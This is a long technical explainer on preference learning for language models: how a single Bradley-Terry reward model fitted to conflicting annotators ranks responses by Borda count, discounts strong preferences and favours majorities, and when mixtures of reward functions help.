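# Fitting a mixture of reward functions to conflicting human preferences

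## What does it mean to learn a reward from people who want different things?

Preference learning means estimating what people value from the choices they make. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, depend on it because almost anyone can pick the answer they prefer from two, even though hardly anyone can write a formula for a good one. Developers use many such choices to estimate a reward function, which gives each response a number (higher means more preferred), and then train the chatbot to write responses that score well.

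The usual method fits one reward function to everyone's choices. This is a fair approximation when people want roughly the same thing and sometimes make mistakes, but a poor one when they want different things. One alternative is to fit a mixture of reward functions, in which each person, or each individual choice, follows one of several reward functions. The developer then has to estimate both the functions and how common each one is. Whether this helps depends a good deal on why people disagreed and on what the dataset records about them.

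### From a comparison to a trained system

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses a typical comparison from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated the answers of 21 language models, as its running example. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator, as researchers call the person choosing between answers, preferred the second, longer answer. The annotator may have cared about the correct name or about the caution, and the choice alone doesn't show which.

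To turn picks into numbers, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Suppose response A has reward 2 and response B has reward 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so annotators pick A 73% of the time. A gap of 3 would raise that to 95%, and equal rewards would lower it to 50%. Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, so comparisons can determine only the differences between rewards.

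Fitting infers rewards from the recorded choices. Maximum likelihood selects the reward function that makes those choices most probable, which is the one that maximises the sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the dataset. If 100 annotators compare A with B and 73 pick A, the best-fitting difference in reward between A and B is ln(73/27), or about 1. Real prompts seldom repeat that often, so developers use a neural network to estimate the rewards. To build this network, called a reward model, they take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that gives a single number, and train it to increase the same sum.

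Under the Bradley–Terry model, the other 27 picks are due to chance, because every annotator mildly prefers A and would pick B 27% of the time. But 73 people who always pick A and 27 who always pick B would produce the same tally and the same fitted reward gap.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train a policy, which is the chatbot's rule π for choosing a response y to a prompt x. The training maximises

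E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the chatbot before this stage and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from it. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate, and a policy free to wander will find responses that score well without being any good. A larger β keeps the policy closer to home.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. The best policy under the RLHF objective has a known form: it multiplies the old probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales. With β = 1 and a reward gap of 1, for instance, the odds of A over B rise by a factor of e, about 2.7. Turned round, this means that the change in the policy's odds already encodes the reward gap:

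r(A) − r(B) = β [log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))]

DPO puts the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. This avoids training a separate reward model and running reinforcement learning, but it still assumes a single reward function.

### Why picks conflict

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a person's choice but is not given to the reward model. It also proves that a single reward model fitted to preferences affected by hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule.

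Annotators may have different goals. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Training on the customers' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who needed the information.

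A single person may also weigh several goals at once. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to score chatbot responses on five qualities. Of the responses that participants rated as emotionally aware, 20.8% were also rated toxic. Someone choosing between such a response and a blander one has to weigh emotional awareness against toxicity, and may not choose the same way every time.

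Sometimes the conflict comes from the instructions. In one part of HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, annotators judged helpfulness, and in another they judged harmlessness. Faced with a dangerous request, the same annotator could prefer a full answer under one instruction and a refusal under the other. A developer who pools the two parts creates a disagreement that no annotator has, and could avoid it by keeping the label that says which part each comparison came from. Conflict is harder to catch when annotators interpret the same instruction differently. As Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. The remedy in that case is better instructions.

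Some of the disagreement is noise or carelessness. Ghafouri and colleagues found a PRISM annotator who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Those scores probably don't reflect any value the annotator holds, but a mixture model could still fit a component to them.

### Three ways to model a choice

Each account of disagreement corresponds to a formula. The single reward function is the Bradley–Terry model as it stands:

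P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

A mixture over types assumes K groups of annotators. Type k makes up a share w_k of the population and has its own reward function r_k:

P(A over B) = Σ_k w_k σ(r_k(A) − r_k(B))

For several objectives inside one decision-maker there are two common forms. With a weighted sum, the person adds up the objectives r_j with weights λ_j and then chooses:

P(A over B) = σ(Σ_j λ_j [r_j(A) − r_j(B)])

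With a ranked list, or lexicographic order, a lower objective counts only when all the higher ones are tied:

A over B if r_1(A) > r_1(B), or if r_1(A) = r_1(B) and r_2(A) > r_2(B), and so on down the list

A mixture applies σ to each type's reward difference and then averages the resulting probabilities, whereas a weighted sum averages the rewards before applying σ, so the two models predict different choices. Suppose one reward function gives responses A and C rewards of 4 and 0, another gives them 0 and 4, and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. If the reward functions belong to two types of people, 69% of choices between A and C go to A. If they are two objectives that everyone shares, the weighted rewards of A and C are 2.8 and 1.2, and 83% of choices go to A. If everyone ranks the first objective strictly above the second, they always choose A.

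A weighted sum is still one reward function, so a person with several goals and steady weights causes no problem for the standard method, but a mixture does. In the example, the population picks A over B 65% of the time and B over C 65% of the time. A single Bradley–Terry model that matched both figures would predict 78% for A over C. The true figure is 69%, because three people in ten keep choosing C no matter how strongly the majority prefers A. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove more generally that no single Bradley–Terry model can represent a mixture of Bradley–Terry models.

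In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) mention versions of DPO that fit mixtures by expectation–maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating which type each person belongs to and refitting each type's model. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022) introduced Lexicographically-Ordered Reward Inference (LORI), which infers a ranked list of objectives rather than a set of groups.

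### Anonymous data and panel data

Much of what a developer can find out about conflicting annotators depends on whether the dataset includes annotator identifiers. Panel data include them, so an analyst can see which comparisons came from the same person, while anonymous data pool the comparisons without them.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that at least three populations could produce an even split in anonymous picks between two responses. Everyone may be wavering between the two, two equal camps may hold firm and opposite views, or nobody may have a preference while the interface forces a choice. A developer would want to act differently in each case, but no number of anonymous picks for that comparison can distinguish them.

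Asking the same person the same question twice changes this. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

P(two people disagree) − P(one person disagrees with their own earlier answer) = τ/2

where τ measures lasting disagreement: score a pick of A as +1 and a pick of B as −1, take each annotator's average over many repetitions, and τ is the variance of those averages across annotators. With two firm camps, two people disagree half the time and nobody contradicts themselves, so τ is 1. With waverers both probabilities are one half and τ is 0. Indifferent people who pick at random also give 0, and it takes a "no preference" button to separate them from the waverers.

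Most panel data contain few exact repeats, but a person's answers to different questions are also informative. Suppose people split evenly between a long and a short answer on one prompt, and again on another. With identifiers, an analyst can check whether the people who chose the long answer the first time did so again the second time. Without identifiers, the analyst sees only two even splits. Tallies across several pairs can still reveal a mixture, as the 69% and 78% above do, but only if the analyst assumes that each individual's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) note in *The Sign Estimator* that estimating a mixture often requires panel data for this kind of reason.

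Suitable data are scarce. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared HH-RLHF and PRISM with Community Alignment, a dataset they built at Meta:

| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Identifier kept? | Median comparisons per annotator | Annotators per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 | 115 | No | Unknown | 1 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | Yes | 19 | 1 |
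| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | Yes | 67 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

The last column matters because the data can't show whether two people disagree about a pair unless both have judged it. Another problem arises when annotators write their own prompts. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who tend to ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like them. Without a record of who asked, a reward model may predict that people in general like jargon in answers to hard medical questions, even though all its training examples of such questions came from experts.

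### How much of the disagreement is systematic?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets with several annotators per comparison. Leaving aside cases where nobody felt strongly, annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. When the researchers read samples of these disagreements to look for causes, they cited length most often, in 38% and 44% of cases respectively. They judged that factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt influenced over three quarters of the disagreements. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed, played a part in 14% and 24%. These causes are the researchers' own interpretations of a small sample (three of them coded 50 cases from each dataset), and a plausible reason for a disagreement does not prove that the same people would disagree in the same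 way again.

In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison. A more recent analysis of this data, *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), examined the 2,885 items on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The experts and the crowd still gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these items and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Noise could explain much of this disagreement, even if both groups had the same standards. Leaving ties aside, four interchangeable annotators who each picked the better response 82% of the time would also produce opposite winners on about 9% of such items. The two experts on an item disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, so experts hardly share one reward function.

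Evidence that ties ratings to annotators' demographics is stronger, since pure noise would not correlate with age or sex. Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did, and that people in their fifties found them 40.6% less helpful than younger people did. (Their headline figure, that raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases, is weaker evidence because it counts any difference on a five-point scale.) Agreement within each group was also modest, with reliability scores between 0.33 and 0.44 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so demographic groups would be poor substitutes for types even though they differ on average.

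Zhang and colleagues at Meta surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among responses that the researchers had written or selected to express different values, such as religious comfort or secular advice. When each person's choices were averaged, people within every country differed substantially in the values they favoured, which is hard to explain by accidental clicks.

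The best evidence on the other side comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, who looked for PRISM annotators who had rated near-identical exchanges more than once. Scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in about a fifth of those pairs, and the median annotator's scores differed by that much on 56% of the pairs they rated. In a second dataset, on harmful prompts, the less consistent half of annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Because this kind of carelessness pushes ratings in one direction, more data does not cancel it out, and a mixture model could easily represent careless annotators as a group of people who are less concerned about harm.

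## What does a single reward model learn from mixed preferences?

Fitting one Bradley–Terry model to choices that come from a mixture causes no visible trouble. Training runs as usual, and every response gets a reward. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what that reward means. Apart from a constant, the training loss is a sum over all pairs of

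(how often the pair appears) × KL(true choice rate ‖ predicted choice rate)

Training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predictions are closest to the true rates, and the pairs that appear most often matter most.

In the earlier example, 70% of people favour A and 30% favour C. The population picks A over B 65.2% of the time, B over C 65.2% and A over C 69.3%. If the three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.49 for A, 0 for B and −0.49 for C. These rewards predict 61.9%, 61.9% and 72.6%, so every prediction is wrong. But the predicted win rates for A have the same total as the actual ones, since 61.9 + 72.6 and 65.2 + 69.3 both equal 134.5. The totals also match for B and C, and these totals determine how the fitted model ranks the responses.

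### Why the ranking follows Borda count

The Borda count of a response a is its average chance of winning against the candidates:

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_c p(a, c)

Here n is the number of candidates, p(a, c) is the share of choices between a and c that go to a, and p(a, a) counts as one half. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards satisfy r(a) > r(b) exactly when BC(a) > BC(b). They assume a finite set of candidates, pairs drawn uniformly at random, unlimited data, and a model that can give each candidate any reward. They also add a small penalty, (λ/2) Σ r(a)², to the loss. Without it, a candidate that always won would have no finite best reward.

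The proof is short. At the best fit, the slope of the loss with respect to each reward is zero, which for response a means

λ r(a) + Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c p(a, c)

The right-hand side is n times the Borda count of a. The left-hand side is F(r(a)), where F(t) = λt + Σ_c σ(t − r(c)) is the same function for every response. Since F always increases with t, the response with the higher Borda count must have the higher reward. When λ = 0, predicted wins equal actual wins, as they did for A.

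The proof doesn't depend on what causes the choice rates, so it applies equally to disagreement between people and to comparisons that annotators made under different instructions.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the balance equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose work came before Bradley and Terry's. It also gives a version of the theorem that doesn't require uniform sampling. If both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, the fitted ranking follows Borda count against opponents from that distribution. Every response must still face the same distribution of opponents, because otherwise F would differ between responses. If a developer compares good responses only with other good ones, the fitted ranking need not follow win rates.

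### The ranking depends on the other candidates

Suppose 60% of the people who ask a chatbot what to have for dinner prefer steak to pasta and pasta to salad. The other 40% are vegetarians, who prefer pasta to salad and salad to steak. Everyone always chooses the dish they prefer, so steak beats both pasta and salad 60% of the time, and pasta always beats salad.

If the three suggestions are equally common in the data, steak wins 60% of its comparisons with the other two. Pasta wins 70%, the average of 40% against steak and 100% against salad, so it gets the highest reward. The fitted model predicts that people will choose pasta over steak 58% of the time, but 60% of them choose steak.

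Now suppose the chatbot rarely suggests salad, so the sampled responses are 10% salad, 45% steak and 45% pasta. Pasta gets far fewer easy wins against salad, and steak now leads with a Borda count of 0.555 to pasta's 0.505. In general, if salad's share is s and steak and pasta split the rest in any proportion, steak's lead over pasta is 0.1 − 0.5s, so the winner changes at s = 20%. People's tastes are the same in both cases, and salad is nobody's first choice.

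This matters for language models because they can phrase one suggestion in many ways, so ten versions of the salad answer count as ten opponents. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues, who weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so that near-copies share a single weight. How well the correction works depends on the chosen measure of distance between responses.

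A compromise like pasta has some merit. Borda count tends to favour responses that few people strongly object to, and a developer might want that from a chatbot with a varied public. The usual complaint, which Halpern and colleagues also report, is that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones. The compromise in my dinner example would be easier to defend if the developer had chosen it, but it resulted from the number of salads in the sample.

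Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting and discard the vote shares. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Steak then comes first no matter how common salad is, and the vegetarians' views don't affect the winner.

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. With equal sampling, the steak-lovers could pretend to prefer salad to pasta. Pasta's average would fall from 70% to 40%, and steak would win.

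### Strong preferences count for less

Borda count has no direct measure of how much anyone cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues make this precise by rewriting it as

BC(a) = E_z[F_z(u(a, z))]

where z stands for the hidden context (such as who is choosing), u(a, z) is the utility of response a in that context, and F_z converts a utility into its percentile among all the candidates. Average utility would be E_z[u(a, z)], without the conversion. For a student who depends on the Pell Grant, hearing about it may be worth a hundred times as much as the next-best advice, but it can only move from one percentile to a slightly higher one.

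A simulation in the same paper shows how far the two can diverge. The options are numbers a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility is a. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin flip makes it either 2a or 0, so the average utility is still a and option 1 is best on average. The fitted rewards instead closely followed Borda count, which gives option 1 a score of 0.55, the same as option 0.45, and gives an option just below 0.8 a score of almost 0.9.

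Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rankings match if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, under a mild condition on that distribution. Disagreement spread evenly over the responses therefore has little effect on the ranking. The simulation breaks the requirement of a shared distribution by concentrating the disagreement on a few options, as controversial topics presumably do.

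Aouad and colleagues describe the same loss of intensity in terms of people. They suppose that each response y has a list of numerical features φ(y), and that a person's reward is the weighted sum βᵀφ(y), where β holds that person's weights. If X is the difference between the features of two responses, the person picks the first with probability σ(Xᵀβ). Average utility has the weights E[β]. The single fitted set of weights, b, has to satisfy a balance condition for each feature:

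E[σ(Xᵀb) X] = E[σ(Xᵀβ) X]

The left side averages over pairs, and the right side over pairs and people. Now suppose X is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ. Stein's lemma, a form of integration by parts, gives E[g(X) X] = Σ E[∇g(X)] for any smooth function g that doesn't grow too fast. The gradient of σ(Xᵀβ) is σ′(Xᵀβ)β, so the condition becomes

Σ E[σ′(Xᵀb)] b = Σ E[σ′(Xᵀβ) β]

Cancelling Σ leaves b multiplied by a positive number on the left, and therefore

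b ∝ E[w(β)β], where w(β) = E_X[σ′(Xᵀβ)]

This is their Proposition 1. The derivative σ′ equals σ(1 − σ), which is the variance of a single choice. It is 0.25 for someone who is equally likely to pick either response and about 0.01 for someone who picks the same response 99% of the time. The fit is a weighted average of people's β, in which the most predictable people get the least weight.

With Gaussian features, people with extremely strong preferences still influence the reward model, but their influence is capped. Aouad and colleagues go too far for this case when they say that such people are ignored in the limit. The weight w(β) does shrink to zero, but β grows at the same rate, so the product w(β)β levels off. With uncorrelated features of unit variance, a person whose β has length 1 contributes a vector of length 0.21, and a person whose β is ten times as long contributes one of length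 0.39. Nobody can contribute a vector longer than 0.40.

The problem remains even when the opposing camps are the same size. In a counterexample from the same paper, one camp puts weights of (2, −1) on two features and the other puts weights of (0, 1) on them. The average is (1, 0), so the second feature should get no weight. But w is about 0.14 for the first camp and 0.21 for the second, so the fitted model gives the second feature nearly a quarter as much weight as the first.

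### A mild majority and a badly hurt minority

The discount is easiest to see with one option and the alternative of doing nothing, which is worth 0 to everyone. In Aouad and colleagues' two-type example, 70% of people gain 1 from the option and 30% lose M. If M = 10, the share of choices that go to the option is

0.7 σ(1) + 0.3 σ(−10) ≈ 0.512

The fitted reward is the log-odds of this rate, ln(0.512/0.488), or about +0.05. Average utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3. The fitted model recommends an option that does more harm than good on average, and raising M barely changes its verdict:

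| Loss to the 30% (M) | Choices for the option | Fitted reward | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.2% | +0.37 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 52.6% | +0.10 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 51.2% | +0.05 | −2.3 |
| 100 | 51.2% | +0.05 | −29.3 |

Someone who loses 10 already rejects the option almost every time, so someone who loses 100 can reject it only slightly more often. If more than about 68.4% of people gain 1, the fitted reward stays positive however large the loss M is for everyone else.

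With only one pair, the Bradley–Terry model reproduces the observed rate exactly, so a developer who checked its predictions against new comparisons would find nothing wrong. The fitted reward is the log-odds of people's average choice rate, and the mistake comes from treating it as an average of their rewards.

How large is this effect with more realistic preferences? Aouad and colleagues tested it on 200 simulated people, which they made by giving a language model the survey answers of real Americans and asking for its probability of choosing each answer. They then fitted a set of weights to each simulated person, so the true average was known. The standard fit pointed 63 degrees away from that average and disagreed with it on about 12% of pairs. Some of the gap may be ordinary estimation error, since the model had 2,880 weights to learn. (A different loss function, the sign estimator,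 did better on the same data.)

Whether strong preferences should count for more is a separate question. The −2.3 figure only makes sense if one person's loss of 10 is ten times as large as another person's gain of 1, and comparisons can't establish that without further assumptions. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A cap on influence might be a reasonable safeguard against them, but it would apply equally to a fanatic and to a student who can't afford college.

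### Lukewarm coffee

In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two annotators who compare coffees at different temperatures, on a scale from −10 to 10. One likes iced coffee, with a favourite at −2.5, and the other likes hot coffee, with a favourite at 2.5. The hot-coffee drinker makes three fifths of the comparisons, and the dataset doesn't record who made which. When the researchers fitted a single-annotator model to this data and treated it as a probability distribution, most of the coffees they drew from it were lukewarm, which neither annotator likes.

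The fitted model favored lukewarm coffee when the data pooled the choices of two people with different tastes, but it recovered both peaks when a single annotator liked both iced and hot coffee.

The result also depends on how the system uses the fitted model. Dumoulin and colleagues drew temperatures in proportion to e^r, so many draws fell in the broad stretch of middling rewards between the two favourites. A policy that picked the highest reward would instead choose the temperature with the top Borda count. In this example that is about 1.3, a somewhat cool version of the hot coffee, which would mostly please one annotator and leave the other with a drink they dislike.

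The researchers repeated the exercise with text. One simulated annotator preferred sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the other preferred 30 to 50. A language model trained on their pooled choices wrote medium-length sentences much more often than models trained only on short sentences or only on long ones.

A reward model trained on real data that pools two objectives also falls between the models trained on each objective alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, one on the harmlessness comparisons, and one on both. They tested each on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful response in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%. On ordinary helpfulness comparisons,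 the combined model agreed with annotators 68.2% of the time, against 72.6% for the helpfulness model and 49.5% for the harmlessness model. The combined model had learned a good deal from both sets of labels, but it still favoured the harmful answer in a quarter of the jailbreak pairs, where the two objectives conflicted most.

### A lower bound on the loss

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, a paper that introduces a method for fitting mixtures, put a floor under the error of a single reward model. Suppose there are K groups and that group k chooses between two responses with probability p_k. For any reward function r, their Theorem 3.2 states that

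L(r) ≥ 2ρK · E_x[Var_k(E_π[p_k])] + H

L(r) is the cross-entropy loss that training minimises. The number ρ is a lower bound on every group's share of the choices for every prompt x. E_π[p_k] is group k's average choice probability over pairs of responses from the policy π, and Var_k is the variance of these averages across groups, with each group weighted equally. H is the loss that would remain even if the model had the group label for each choice and predicted that group's probabilities perfectly. The variance term is therefore a lower bound on the extra loss from making the same prediction for every group.

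The proof uses the fact that the extra loss is an average, weighted by group share, of the KL divergences between each group's probabilities and the model's prediction. By Pinsker's inequality, each divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities. Replacing each group's share by ρ can only lower the total. The sum of squared differences is smallest when the prediction is the groups' mean, so the resulting lower bound is proportional to the variance of the groups' probabilities.

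As stated, the bound has a weakness. If both responses in a pair are independent draws from the same policy, each is as likely to come first as second, and every group's average probability is one half. The variance is then zero no matter how much the groups disagree. The fix is to take the variance for each pair before averaging over pairs:

L(r) ≥ 2ρK · E_{x, pairs}[Var_k(p_k)] + H

The same proof gives this version if it skips the step that averages over pairs first.

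In the two-type example with M = 10, the groups choose the option with probabilities 0.731 and almost 0. These probabilities have a variance of 0.134, ρ is 0.3 and K is 2, so the extra loss must be at least 0.16. The actual extra loss is 0.285, because the best single prediction, 51.2%, has a loss of 0.693, and a model given each person's type could reach 0.408.

But the single Bradley–Terry model predicts the pooled rate perfectly in that example, so the bound can't reflect a defect in the Bradley–Terry formula, which the proof never uses. The same bound applies to any model that doesn't use information about which group is choosing, including a mixture that makes one pooled prediction for everyone. The theorem is better read as measuring the value of knowing the group, although Shen and colleagues present it as a limitation of single Bradley–Terry models. A mixture can get below the bound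 only if the prompt, the person's earlier choices or some other clue helps to identify the group.

### Why a larger network or more data doesn't help

A larger network does remove one kind of error. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and colleagues that a reward model linear in a fixed set of features can rank response B above response A even when every annotator prefers A, because the same few weights have to fit all the other comparisons too. With unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give each response its own reward cannot make this mistake, because it ranks by Borda count, and a response that everyone prefers to another always has the higher Borda count.

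Beyond that point, adding capacity doesn't improve the fit. A network of any size still gives each response a single reward, so it can't match the choice rates in the opening example. A network that took both responses as input together could match all three rates, but it would still have to make the same prediction for both types of people.

More data has a similar limit. Pukdee and colleagues trained small networks on simulated comparisons among 16 items, once with choice rates that followed a Bradley–Terry model and once with rates altered so that no such model could match them but the best-fitting rewards stayed the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the average error in predicted choice rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points in the first case, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 in the second. The learned rewards moved closer to the best-fitting ones in both cases,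 so training was working in the second case too, but it was converging on rewards that couldn't reproduce the choice rates.

Changing the algorithm doesn't guarantee the right answer either, if the aim is average utility and the data are anonymous comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every deterministic method ranks average utility incorrectly for some population, even with unlimited samples of every pair. The two-type example shows why, because populations with M = 10 and M = 100 produce almost exactly the same choices, as does a population in which everyone mildly likes the option and gives it a reward of 0.05. More comparisons of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 51.2% that all three populations share.

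## When does averaging incompatible objectives do harm?

Some critics complain that averaging people's preferences produces a compromise nobody wants, like the lukewarm coffee in the previous section. Others complain that it gives the majority everything. The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) illustrates the second complaint with a group of annotators, 60% of whom prefer direct answers and 40% of whom prefer answers with caveats. Training on the average would make the chatbot direct, which would suit the 40% poorly.

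Averaging can lead to a compromise, a takeover by one group's preferences, or neither, depending on what the developer averages and how quickly people's satisfaction falls as the result moves away from what they like best.

### Three things a developer can average

Averaging utilities means scoring each response y as Σ_i w_i u_i(y), where u_i is person i's true utility and the weights w_i are positive and sum to one. The developer then looks for the response with the highest score.

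The standard method pools choices by fitting one reward function to everyone's comparisons. The resulting ranking follows Borda count and can differ from the ranking by average utility.

Averaging parameters means fitting a separate model to each person and then taking the mean of the models' parameters. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) fitted 1.3 million such models to data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. If each person's reward is a weighted sum of features, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the rewards. This isn't true of neural networks in general, and a network built by averaging two networks' weights may behave like neither of them.

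### Can an average be bad for everyone?

If the developer averages people's true utilities with positive weights, the chosen response can't be worse for everyone than another available response. Suppose y has the highest weighted average, but everyone would be better off with z, so u_i(z) > u_i(y) for every person i. Multiplying each inequality by that person's weight and adding them up gives z a higher average than y, which contradicts the choice of y.

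The argument holds even if one person's utility can't be compared with another's, because measuring someone's utility on a larger scale only increases that person's weight, and the proof works for any positive weights. It also holds with the KL penalty in RLHF. If a policy maximises average reward minus the penalty, no policy that stays at least as close to the original chatbot can give every group a higher expected reward.

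Exact averaging does not produce "an outcome nobody wants" in the sense that everyone would prefer the same alternative. It may well produce an outcome that is nobody's first choice, but people often accept such outcomes, for example when they share a thermostat.

### Favourite points at 0 and 10

Suppose two people have to share a chatbot and disagree about how formal it should sound. On a scale from 0 to 10, one prefers 0 and the other prefers 10.

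Suppose two people's favourites are 10 units apart, and each person's loss is the square of the distance from their favourite. At the midpoint, both lose 25. At either end, one loses nothing and the other loses 100, an average of 50. The midpoint therefore has the lowest average loss and is a sensible choice.

Now suppose each person's utility is e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance from their favourite. This equals 1 at the favourite and 0.61 one step away, but only about 0.000004 for both people at the midpoint. The average utility at either end is 0.5, so maximising the average selects one of the ends. More generally, if utility is e^(−d²/(2s²)), the midpoint maximises the average only when the width s is at least 5, half the distance between the two favourites.

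| Shape of each person's utility | Best point with equal weights | Best point with 60% of the weight on the person who likes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss grows with the square of the distance | 5 | 4 |
| Loss grows in proportion to the distance | Anywhere from 0 to 10 | 0 |
| Sharp peak at the favourite | 0 or 10 | 0 |

Averaging parameters is less careful. If a developer stores each person's favourite point as a parameter and takes the mean, the answer is 5 whatever the shape. With sharp peaks this really is bad for everyone, because a coin toss between 0 and 10 would give each person an expected utility of 0.5. (A chatbot can toss such a coin, since its policy is a set of probabilities.)

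Pooled choices have a different problem. Someone who always picks the option closer to their favourite makes the same choices under all three shapes, so the fitted reward function is the same whether the midpoint is a good compromise or a useless one. If the candidates are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the two people make equally many comparisons, every point has a Borda count of one half, so the fitted model gives every point the same reward.

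### A disputed feature and a shared one

The 60/40 example looks different when utility is a weighted sum of features. Suppose the features are directness, from −1 (full of caveats) to 1 (blunt), and cheerfulness, also from −1 to 1. One group has weights β₁ = (3, 0.1), so its members strongly prefer directness and slightly prefer cheerfulness. The other has β₂ = (−3, 0.1) and wants caveats as strongly as the first group wants directness.

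When the groups are the same size, the average is (0, 0.1). The directness weights cancel out, leaving only cheerfulness to optimise, although each person cares about it a thirtieth as much as directness. A strongly optimised chatbot will be as cheerful as possible and could be blunt or cautious by accident. No alternative would please both groups more, but the result is fragile because the cheerfulness weight is so small. A majority of just 51.7%, or a modest error in the estimates, would give directness as much weight as cheerfulness.

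With a 60/40 split, the average weights are 0.6 for directness and 0.1 for cheerfulness. The best response is then completely blunt and completely cheerful, which gives the majority 3.1 and the minority −2.9. An equally cheerful response with neutral directness would give everyone 0.1. The majority gets its way entirely on directness because, in a weighted sum, every step towards bluntness adds the same value. If utility instead fell with the square of the distance from each group's preferred extreme, full bluntness or full caution, the average would favour a directness of only 0.2.

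The KL penalty determines how far training shifts the chatbot toward blunt answers. If we ignore cheerfulness and assume the chatbot originally gives blunt and cautious answers equally often, training on the 60/40 average with β = 1 makes 77% of its answers blunt. With β = 0.1, more than 99.99% are blunt.

Pooling the choices wouldn't help the minority here. When features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the formula of Aouad and colleagues discounts both groups equally, because their weight vectors have the same length. The pooled fit therefore points in the same direction as the true average.

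Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied this effect for a majority and a minority with weight vectors of length 1. They assumed that the differences between options point in every direction equally often, and calculated the share of disputes the minority wins after averaging. The minority always wins less than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. Their geometry implies that a 30% minority wins about 26% of disputes when the two vectors are at right angles, but about 12.5% when they are 150 degrees apart. In the 60/40 example, where the vectors are almost opposite, the 40% would win about 4%.

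Those figures assume that both groups report their weights honestly. If both can misreport them, Feffer and colleagues find that the majority wins every dispute whenever the game has a stable outcome in which neither group randomises. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) also found, in a simulation with Moral Machine data, that pooling people's choices tended to favour the majority. The single model fitted to the pooled choices made the same decision as approval voting, which picks the option approved by the most voters, in 84% of rounds.

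### A unanimous preference that the fit reverses

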